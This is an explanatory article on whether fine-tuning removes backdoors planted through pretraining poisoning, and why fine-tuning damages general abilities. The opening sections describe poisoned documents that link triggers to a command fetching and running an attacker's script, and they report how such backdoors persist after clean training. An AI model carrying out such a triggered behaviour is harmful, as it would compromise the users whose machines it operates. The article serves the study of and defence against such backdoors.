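# Can fine-tuning remove a backdoor planted in pretraining, and why does it often make a model worse?

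## Pretraining, fine-tuning and backdoors: what the question means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training. They begin with a long, general stage called pretraining, then run shorter stages, called fine-tuning, on smaller, chosen sets of data. A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in the weights, usually one that serves an attacker. The model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and sets off that behaviour.

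Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the backdoor, so enough ordinary fine-tuning might gradually remove it. Whether this works depends on what each stage of training does, how the backdoor got in, and what counts as "removed".

### From web text to agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained a model with four billion weights, small enough to follow through every stage of training. The finished model is an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

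The model's weights started as random numbers. In pretraining, the training program takes a stretch of text, checks the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. These adjustments are meant to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Hu and colleagues repeated this over about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, which took four and a half days on 16 H200 processors. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently and has picked up a great deal of knowledge but has not learned to take instructions in a conversation.

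Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses nearly the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on different text. The 4B model trained on about 135,000 worked examples, half of them command-line tasks and half general instructions, plus about 15,000 safe answers to sensitive requests. During SFT, a model also learns its chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's words from its own. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) came next, using 9,369 pairs of answers, one safer than the other. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the SFT model.

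The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL). The model made ten passes through 200 command-line tasks, attempting each task sixteen times per pass. A program scored the attempts, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely, without giving the model correct answers to copy.

Developers call all the training after pretraining "post-training", and it is short by comparison. According to the times Hu and colleagues list, pretraining the 4B model took about 1,700 processor-hours and everything afterwards took about 100. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was also lower after pretraining. It peaked at 0.001 in pretraining, 0.00004 in SFT and 0.000001 in DPO. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a full-scale open model, with 5.93 trillion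 tokens for pretraining Olmo 3 7B and 45 billion for post-training the whole Olmo 3 family.

Hu and colleagues used full-weight fine-tuning for SFT and DPO, so training could change all four billion weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, one of the larger weight matrices in the 4B model, W, measures 2,560 by 9,728, or about 25 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. If B is 2,560 by 16 and A is 16 by 9,728, LoRA trains only about 197,000 numbers, under 1% as many as W contains. The developer chooses the dimension that B and A share, called the rank. With a rank of 16, the addition can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions.

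*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both methods as fine-tuning, as does most of the field. Of the two, only LoRA lets a developer ship the addition as a separate file, called an adapter. Anyone who detaches the adapter has the original model back, along with whatever pretraining put into it.

### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure one

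Hu and colleagues planted the backdoor in the 4B model by poisoning its pretraining text. Documents that tied a trigger to a harmful command made up 0.1% of the corpus. In one set of models, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would appear on a computer at that company without an attacker's help. In another, it was a row of ten rare East Asian full stops. The command fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it. Li and colleagues list triggers that aren't specific strings, such as long text templates, topics and cues that work across languages, and they prefer to think of a trigger as a pattern of conditions.

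The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. It should be read alongside the false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs on which the same behaviour appears. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report both for backdoored software-repair agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. One variant they trained misbehaved on 99% of clean inputs. Whatever its ASR, that model had no real backdoor, because the trigger made almost no difference. For the 4B model and the smaller models in its family, Hu and colleagues found the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples when they removed the trigger.

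*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines persistence as the ASR measured again after the model has undergone further training or a defence.

A backdoor's measured success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the test allows. A model samples its output, so the same prompt can give a harmless answer on one run and the attacker's command on the next. Pass@k is the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears at least once in k attempts. If each attempt produces the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others, the expected Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 32, that is 48% for p = 2% and 90% for p = 7%. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32, reasoning that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Zhan and colleagues generate one continuation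 per input. A result of 90% in the first study and 7% in the second could therefore describe equally dangerous models, so comparing the two without this conversion would be misleading.

Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors because their questions don't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests after pretraining, and an unpoisoned twin averaged 58.3%. At the end of post-training, their scores on command-line tasks were still close. A clumsily installed backdoor can lower scores, but a customer who has never seen the clean version can't tell whether the model is backdoored or just mediocre. Testing for a backdoor directly requires its trigger, or something close enough to set it off, and a developer who inherits a backdoor usually has neither.

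### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker who can only publish text may be able to influence a model through its pretraining data. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who plants documents on the web, does not know the developer's training recipe or chat template, and cannot control where in the corpus the documents appear. Fendley and colleagues call this kind of attack data poisoning.

An attacker who supplies the model itself has far more control and can train the backdoor in directly, measure how well it works, and adjust it before releasing the weights. Fendley and colleagues call an attack model poisoning when the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data. In the version that Zhan and colleagues study, the attacker also knows what kind of task the customer wants the model for, but not the customer's training data.

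Researchers also install backdoors themselves, to have a known one to study. They often do this by fine-tuning a finished model, because pretraining a new one for every experiment costs too much. The best-known example is the 2024 sleeper agents study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Because the experimenters know the trigger, they can measure the backdoor before and after any treatment, which nobody can do with a backdoor found in the wild.

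The evidence so far is against assuming that a result about one route holds for the others. Zhan and colleagues began with a 7B model whose backdoor fired on every triggered input, and clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut that to 20%. In Hu and colleagues' 4B model, the backdoor hardly showed after pretraining, but after clean SFT its attack success rate was 92.0% (Pass@32). Their explanation is that the base model had not yet learned the chat template, so it could not act on the link it had picked up between trigger and behavior.

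Details can decide the outcome even within a single route. When Hu and colleagues kept the file-path trigger, the command and the amount of poison the same but wrote the documents as sample conversations instead of plain statements of the rule, the final figure for the 4B model dropped from 92.7% to 3.2%. Li and colleagues exclude pretraining poisoning from their survey of fine-tuning security because the resources it takes and the defences against it are so different.

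### Why developers face the question

Few companies pretrain their own large models. Many take a model whose weights another company has published and train it further, but they cannot inspect everything that went into the original training.

Composer 2, a coding agent from the software company Cursor, is a recent example. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the team chose Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, partly based on tests of coding knowledge. They continued its pretraining on text that was mostly code, added a short SFT phase, and finished with large-scale RL that updated all the weights. Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users asked about references to Kimi they had noticed, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that about a quarter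 of the computing behind the final model went into the base model. Cursor used the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5.

None of this is evidence of a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, but the question matters to a company in Cursor's position, which could worry less about where its base model came from if clean training reliably erased backdoors. Cursor's own training made up about three-quarters of the computing for Composer 2, whereas post-training made up between 5 and 6% of the processor time for the 4B model in the experiments. The small experiments can't settle whether that much more training removes correspondingly more of what a model learned earlier.

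The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pointed out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner Anysphere had used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The committees are worried about China in particular, but a backdoor in a model from any other country would spread the same way.

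### What "removed" can mean

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a suspect model and then sees no bad behaviour. At minimum, this means the behaviour did not appear in the tests, which may have missed it. Zhan and colleagues tested their 3B agent after clean SFT. The backdoor fired on none of 100 inputs when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a session, but on 8 of 100 when it came at randomly chosen points. The 4B base model is a starker example, because its backdoor was barely visible after pretraining but became obvious soon afterwards.

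Suppression is a stronger condition. Training has made the behaviour rarer, perhaps so rare that it no longer appears, but enough of the link between trigger and behaviour survives for it to return with more training or different inputs. A 30B agent in the same study may be an example. After clean SFT, its backdoor still fired on 6% of inputs with an early trigger. The rate rose to 12% after clean RL, which involved neither the trigger nor the harmful command. Zhan and colleagues say they do not know why it rose or whether the rise would repeat.

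Erasure means that the link between the trigger and the backdoor behavior is gone and that further training does not bring it back. Further training here excludes training that teaches the link afresh, since almost any model can learn a backdoor from new poisoned data. Erasure is what a developer wants, but it is hard to prove because it must hold for every input and every later round of training. Passing many tests makes erasure more believable but cannot prove it, and a single failed test can refute it.

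### The puzzle

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Li and colleagues found, for instance, that entirely harmless training examples can weaken a chat model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

The 30B agent lost most of its ability to repair software when Zhan and colleagues installed a backdoor in it. It solved 101 of 300 repair tasks before and 20 afterwards. They installed the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on matched pairs, each containing a triggered example with a harmful response and a clean example with a normal one. The model then went through the kind of clean training a developer would do, and the count fell to 16 after SFT on successful repairs and to 14 after RL on more repair tasks. At the end, with the trigger placed at random points, the backdoor still fired on 8% of inputs. The backdoored 7B agent also kept its backdoor under the same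 clean training, but it got better at its tasks.

In the 30B case, the backdoor survived fine-tuning, but the model could no longer repair software. Neither of the obvious accounts of fine-tuning fits this result. If fine-tuning overwrites whatever its examples do not exercise, the backdoor should have disappeared first, because no clean example exercises it. If fine-tuning barely disturbs what a model has already learned, the model should still have been able to repair software.

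## Why fine-tuning damages abilities it was not aimed at

The 30B agent that lost its ability to repair software is an extreme case of forgetting, in which training on new data makes a model worse at tasks it could already do. Some forgetting is expected, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights only to lower the loss on the new examples. If those examples contain no French, for instance, training won't correct an adjustment that makes the model worse at French.

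In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) produced the effect in a language model with just two million weights. They trained it on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. The forgetting vanished when they mixed in problems from the earlier tasks that the model had generated itself, so the model's small size was not the cause.

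### How damage grows with drift

Call the weights before fine-tuning θ and the change that fine-tuning makes to them d. Both are lists with one number per weight. L_old is the model's average loss on the old tasks. When d is small, calculus gives a good approximation to the old loss after the change:

L_old(θ + d) ≈ L_old(θ) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The gradient, g, lists how steeply the old loss rises as each weight increases. The term g·d multiplies each slope by the change in that weight and adds up the results. The Hessian, H, is a square table of curvatures, which measure how quickly each slope changes as each weight increases. The expression dᵀHd multiplies each entry in that table by the changes in the two weights it corresponds to and adds up the products. If only one weight changes, this is that weight's curvature times the square of the change.

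Pretraining moves the weights towards a minimum of the loss on general text, where the slopes g are close to zero. Most of the damage therefore comes from the last term, which grows with the square of the drift. In a direction where the curvature is 4, a drift of 0.1 adds ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the loss, and a drift of 0.3 adds ½ × 4 × 0.3² = 0.18, nine times as much. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, an extra 0.02 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 2% less probability, and an extra 0.18 means about 16% less.

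The slopes are small for pretraining text as a whole, but they may be larger for a single skill, because a change that helps one skill can hurt another and the effects cancel in the total. The term g·d can therefore matter for a single skill, and it can have either sign, which is one way fine-tuning can improve an ability that nobody trained. The damage also depends on direction, since the weights can move far in some directions with almost no harm, while a short move in a direction of high curvature does real harm. A model's sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it is highest.

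Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, used a similar expansion to derive an upper bound on the damage from a single training step. The bound's main term is proportional to η√L, where η is the learning rate and L is the loss on the current batch of new examples. One step moves the weights by η times the gradient of the new loss, and that gradient can be large only when the model predicts the new examples badly. At a fixed learning rate, the main term is twice as large for a batch with a loss of 4 as for a batch with a loss of 1. The risk is therefore greatest at the start of fine-tuning and with unfamiliar material. Actual damage may be well below the bound, and the paper does not claim that the bound is tight.

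### Learning rate

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of assistant conversations, at a range of learning rates. A higher learning rate means longer steps, which would be expected to cause more drift in the same number of steps, so they compared checkpoints that had fitted the new data equally well, as measured by training loss. Every model lost some general ability on a set of six tests, and lost more at higher learning rates.

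To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning rotated the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Along a single update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but the improvement on the new data grew more slowly, because the loss curve flattens as the step gets longer. To use invented figures, if a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 0.01, a step twice as long might lower the loss by 0.16 and rotate them by 0.02. Lowering the loss by 0.80 then takes eight short steps and 0.08 of rotation, or five long steps and 0.10 of rotation. The longer steps reach the same loss sooner but leave the representations further from where they started.

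Marek and colleagues found the same pattern in models with six million weights, which they pretrained on English and fine-tuned on Spanish until all had the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning preserved more English, but each further reduction helped less. At low rates, halving the rate doubled the training time and eventually preserved no additional English.

A lower learning rate may also make the model learn less. Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on facts about 200 invented authors. Standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised its accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered its scores on four general tests by an average of 9.6 points. With a small learning rate, the average drop was only 1.5 points, but accuracy reached just 65.8%.

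In a short run, however, lowering the learning rate can leave a model worse at things it used to do. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that one pass through a set of reasoning examples lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a learning rate five times lower, the score dropped to 40.5%. This may be partly because the model trained at the lower rate was less far along. It scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 44.3% for the other model. But after a second pass raised its AIME score to 39.0%, its IFEval score was still only 41.6%. The two models never had exactly equal training, so this result does not overturn the comparison at matched loss.

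### Long pretraining and sharpness

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, even when it improves the base model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took saved copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, choosing the learning rate that worked best for the new task. The base models kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token model did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token model, by up to 3% on the instruction-following test and 2% on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

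They then repeated the test with random noise instead of fine-tuning. They pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and added the noise to the final weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer the model had trained. Random noise contains no task, so the damage could not have come from the content of a new task. In terms of the expansion above, d was the same size and H had grown. With more pretraining, performance after the noise first improved, because the base model was improving, and then declined once the growing sensitivity to noise outweighed that improvement.

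Rofin and colleagues trace much of this sensitivity to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In the simplest case, the loss is ½hx², where x is one weight's distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηh)x. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther from it than before. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of regions where the curvature exceeds 2/η. Lowering the rate raises this limit, which lets the weights settle in regions with higher curvature.

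The evidence comes partly from two models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then cut it. Estimated sharpness stayed flat through the constant phase and rose steeply during the cut. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The final learning rate also doesn't explain everything, since Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and sensitivity still grew with the number of training tokens. A longer run spends more steps at low rates, so the two explanations may overlap.

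It is unclear how much this matters for larger models. Springer and colleagues did not see the reversal in OLMo-7B, which they tracked up to 3 trillion training tokens.

### Running out of room

A model can also forget because it has no room left. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits of information per weight, so one with six million weights would hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish text, about 17,000 tokens per weight, and a second on 20 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for any change in the models' predictions on text like the pretraining data.

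The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and the strength of the penalty only changed how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish. A related test varied the amount of pretraining and the size of the model. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss in Spanish but forgot a great deal. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach that loss even after 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

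This differs from the damage that drift does, because here the training was actively protecting English and still could not preserve it. But few models are this close to capacity. Llama-3-8B was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per weight. The 4B model that Hu and colleagues poisoned had 25 per weight, so it should have had ample room to learn its new tasks and keep everything else, including the backdoor. Lack of capacity is a good explanation for forgetting in small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run. For most of the other experiments here, we have to look for the causes in the training.

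### Answers from elsewhere, and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with RL by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six general benchmarks. As the model got better at the new task, its general scores barely moved with RL but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop in general scores.

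RL differs from SFT in two obvious ways. It learns from the model's own current answers instead of someone else's, and it also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT doesn't use. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task and found that the source of the answers explained why RL forgot less. A version of RL that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as the full version. A method that learned from both right and wrong answers, but took them from outside the model, forgot about as much as SFT.

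The answers also have to be recent. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that SFT on answers collected once from the original model, before training, still caused severe forgetting. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting, probably because the model changes as it trains and its early answers soon stop resembling what it would write now.

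Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of RL through KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The model could learn to be right every time by dropping C and keeping A and B in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25, or by always answering B because B was the answer in the training data. With q for the new probabilities and p for the original ones, the divergence is the sum of q × log(q/p) over the answers, which is 0.22 for the first solution and 1.61 for the second. RL tends towards the nearer solution because it only reweights answers the model already gives, while SFT moves the model towards the answers in its training data, however far that takes it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human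 Feedback* (2025) similarly contrasts SFT, which averages its loss over answers from the training data, with RL, which averages over answers from the model being trained.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether distance from the original model determines forgetting by training a small network on pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, then fine-tuning it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different sets of labels were correct. They measured forgetting on the clothes. Divergence from the original network, measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL (R² = 0.96). SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused less forgetting than RL. In the language models, divergence explained less of the variation (R² = 0.71).

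This is a problem for the drift formula. Distance in the weights predicted forgetting poorly, with an R² of 0.34, which is understandable because the formula depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. But a measure that gave more weight to sensitive directions, much as H does, reached only 0.58. The expansion explains well why small changes do little harm and larger ones do disproportionately more, but it does not reliably rank training methods whose changes are large. KL divergence ranks them better, though Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why KL divergence on the new task predicts damage to old ones, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

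The advantage of RL is also harder to see in models that companies have released. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found the two methods similar enough to report together. One of the worst cases in their study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, was trained with the same RL algorithm that Shenfeld and colleagues used. These models differ in their data, length of training and starting point, so they are a weaker test of the method itself. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a model has kept its abilities just because its last stage of training was RL.

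### How much models lose

A model can forget many answers during fine-tuning and keep the same average score if it learns equally many others. Harmon and colleagues therefore checked the same questions before and after training, across nearly 30 combinations of model and training and 12 public benchmarks. They counted the answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right.

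Because the questions were multiple choice, they also subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions before and after training, and guesses whenever it does not know the answer. On average, three-quarters of its guesses are wrong, so if it gets 40% of questions wrong, it must have guessed right on another 13.3%. It also misses 40% of questions after training, so guessing alone should turn about 0.133 × 0.4, or 5.3%, of all questions from right to wrong.

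The table gives some of Harmon and colleagues' results after this correction. Each figure is a percentage of all the questions in that group.

| Original model | Further training | All: lost / gained | Culture: lost / gained | Mathematics: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | General instructions | 8.2 / 11.0 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 4.2 / 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | More pretraining, on code | 7.6 / 6.2 | 10.9 / 10.0 | 7.4 / 3.2 |
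| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning examples (R1 Distill) | 9.3 / 15.4 | 29.0 / 2.8 | 3.3 / 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reasoning (QwQ) | 5.4 / 10.3 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | A small set of reasoning examples (LIMO) | 2.6 / 6.2 | 3.7 / 7.5 | 1.3 / 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics (OpenMath2) | 28.8 / 4.2 | 49.9 / 0.5 | 17.1 / 6.9 |

Most of these models lost between 3% and 10% of the answers and gained more than they lost. Mathematics and logic usually improved, often by a wide margin. Science and technology also tended to improve. In that group, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B lost 5.4% and gained 11.9%. The largest losses were in "culture", but that group contains only two tests, one about sport and one about recommending films, so it is weak evidence about culture in general. Larger models usually lost somewhat less. For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, the share of answers lost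 fell from 8.5% at 3 billion weights to 6.7% at 32 billion.

Narrow training can do far more damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular downloads for mathematics or coding, and Tang and colleagues trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. Scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. The coding models' average score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 20.1% to 55.5%. But their average fell from 75.0% to 45.1% on IFEval, which tests following instructions, and from 95.9% to 62.2% on CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation. Planning scores fell less, from 77.0% to 65.9%.

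The gap between the two studies comes partly from their choice of tests. Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and gave base models worked examples to teach them the format. Tang and colleagues included several tests that depend on following instructions about how to answer, an ability that narrow fine-tuning seems to damage easily. Their average is also a net change in score, and it covers only abilities they chose because fine-tuning might harm them. Neither study's figure is a typical loss for fine-tuning in general.

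Which skills suffer depends on the model as well as the training data. When Prashant and colleagues used standard SFT to teach two models the same facts about invented authors, Qwen3-4B lost 19.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 9.4 on IFEval. Llama-3-8B lost only 3.6 on MMLU but 21.7 on IFEval. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the models lost 2.0 and 0.3 points respectively, so a developer who checked only that benchmark could easily miss the damage.

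### Lost, or only out of reach

A lower score can mean that fine-tuning has destroyed an ability or that the model no longer uses it when it should. Some of the worst results look like the second case. After fine-tuning, Tang and colleagues' nutrition models often responded to messages unrelated to food, such as "Hello, world!", with a carbohydrate estimate. They recognised such messages 22.6% of the time, down from 98.8%. When asked about a meal in another language, they answered in that language 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. Training on English meal descriptions seems unlikely to have erased the models' ability to tell a greeting from a description of a meal. More likely, they had learned to treat every message as a request for nutritional information.

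According to a summary by Harmon and colleagues, Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task it faces but leaves the underlying ability in place. A pretrained model has been trained on many kinds of text and has to infer from the prompt which kind of continuation fits. Fine-tuning on a single task makes that task the most likely inference, even when the prompt calls for something else. Later work by Zheng and colleagues on "spurious forgetting" similarly attributes some apparent losses to a change in how the model applies the knowledge it has.

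If the model still has the ability, a different prompt should bring some of it back. Harmon and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5 models after extra pretraining on code. With a plain chat prompt, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. But many had answered a general question and then carried on into code, or put the answer inside the code, where the scoring program could not find it. When Harmon and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompt, they measured much less forgetting. Models trained heavily on code reasoning had a similar problem, sometimes giving a number when the question asked for the letter beside it. Such mistakes may also help explain how training on mathematics could make a model such as OpenMath2 lose more correct mathematics answers than it gained.

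Abilities can also come back with more training, even when that isn't the goal. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the model with the lower learning rate fell from 61.8% to 58.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after one pass through the reasoning examples. After a second pass through the same examples, it scored 69.4%. The examples were not meant to reteach the material on that test, so the model had probably kept the knowledge when its score fell. Its instruction-following had not recovered by then, so recovery in one ability does not guarantee recovery in another.

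Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, went further by trying to restore general abilities without changing the fine-tuned weights. They attached a small side network, about 0.13% of the main model's size, that adjusts the main model's final internal state before each token is produced. On models fine-tuned for fields that the repair system had not trained on, this brought general scores back to 93.4% of the original models' average. A network that small could hardly contain everything the benchmarks test, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still available inside the main model. However, the repair system had itself learned from labelled examples of general tasks, so it may have supplied some of the missing skill.

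These models had also been fine-tuned with LoRA, which left their original weights intact. LoRA models can still forget badly while the adapter is attached. Prashant and colleagues' Qwen3-4B lost an average of 7.4 points with its adapter attached, so forgetting of that size evidently does not require overwriting the weights that hold an ability.

Real loss is harder to demonstrate, but there is good evidence of it in small models. The strongest comes from Marek and colleagues, whose heavily pretrained model could not improve its Spanish while keeping its English, even when the training penalised it for changing. A better prompt cannot recover information that the weights have no capacity to store. Springer and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made small models worse at predicting ordinary web text. That test requires no answer format, so formatting errors, the usual explanation for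 a low benchmark score, cannot explain the result. A shift in the kind of text the model predicts could still account for part of the damage.

A drop in a benchmark score is weak evidence that a large model has lost an ability. Different prompts can show that the ability is still there. A small amount of retraining can also show this, if the model regains the ability faster than a model without it could learn it. We cannot tell from the 30B agent's collapse at software repair alone whether it no longer understands software or has stopped applying what it understands.

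## Ways to specialise a model and keep its general ability

A developer can try to protect an ability without knowing whether fine-tuning would destroy it or only make it inaccessible. Most remedies change the training, either by adding a term to the loss or by limiting how the weights can change. Others edit the weights after training, and one changes only how the developer runs the model.

### Replay and the KL penalty

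Ordinary fine-tuning forgets because nothing in its loss refers to the old tasks. Replay adds a term that does:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the loss on the new examples, L_replay is a loss on text that resembles the earlier training data, and λ sets the weight of L_replay. Marek and colleagues compared two versions of L_replay. The simpler one is the usual next-token loss, which trains the model to predict this text. The other is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on the text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty grows as the two models' probabilities for each token move apart.

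Training on old text and applying a KL penalty on it both require pretraining data, which few developers publish. The original model can generate a substitute. Pretraining trains it to give each continuation roughly the probability it had in the corpus, so text sampled from it resembles the corpus. On such text, the two methods push the weights in the same direction on average. For example, if the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3 after some phrase, 70% of its samples continue with "Paris". Training on enough of these samples pulls the new model back to 0.7 and 0.3, where the KL penalty is also zero. The penalty is less noisy because it compares all the probabilities at once instead of relying on one sampled token.

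Chat models are awkward to sample from because they are designed to take a user's message as input. But when Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, it still generated text that resembled pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program.

After the experiment with four small tasks, Marek and colleagues tried replay on a model with 205 million weights, which they pretrained on educational web text and fine-tuned on ten million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty caused the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as the real corpus. Next-token training on the replay text was only slightly worse. They then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.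 The KL penalty again removed nearly all of the forgetting, whether the replay text came from the model or from the public corpus behind OLMo 3, an unrelated model. Next-token training on the OLMo corpus, however, caused more forgetting than using no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that Llama had to learn the OLMo corpus as a second new subject. A developer who mixes in generic web text as a precaution could increase forgetting in the same way.

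In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) found something similar with instruction data and a much larger model. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote 100,000 instructions of the kind it had presumably trained on. Three models answered each instruction several times and scored the answers, and Ding and Wang kept the best. They then fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 83% regenerated data and 17% medical questions. Its average score on four general tests went from 39.00 to 39.21. When they replaced the regenerated data with any of eight public instruction sets, the average fell to between 35.91 and 38.81. The score for hard mathematics fell most, from 23.34 to 15.41 in the worst case.

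The tables include no score for medical questions, so the model may have kept its general ability partly by learning little medicine. Some of the replay answers came from stronger models such as GPT-4, which may account for the small gain. When Llama wrote one answer to each instruction with no filtering, the average was 38.81, no better than the best public set.

### How much old text is enough

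Ding and Wang's mixture was mostly replay, but much less pretraining data can be enough. For *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on twelve kinds of text, replacing up to 5% of the fine-tuning data with the model's own pretraining data. They report that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting. Adding that much hardly changed the best loss the models reached on the new text, though they needed more steps to reach it. When new data was scarce, a little pretraining data could even improve results on the new task, because the model overfitted more slowly.

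Across 1,500 runs, this formula predicted the rise in pretraining loss well:

rise = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

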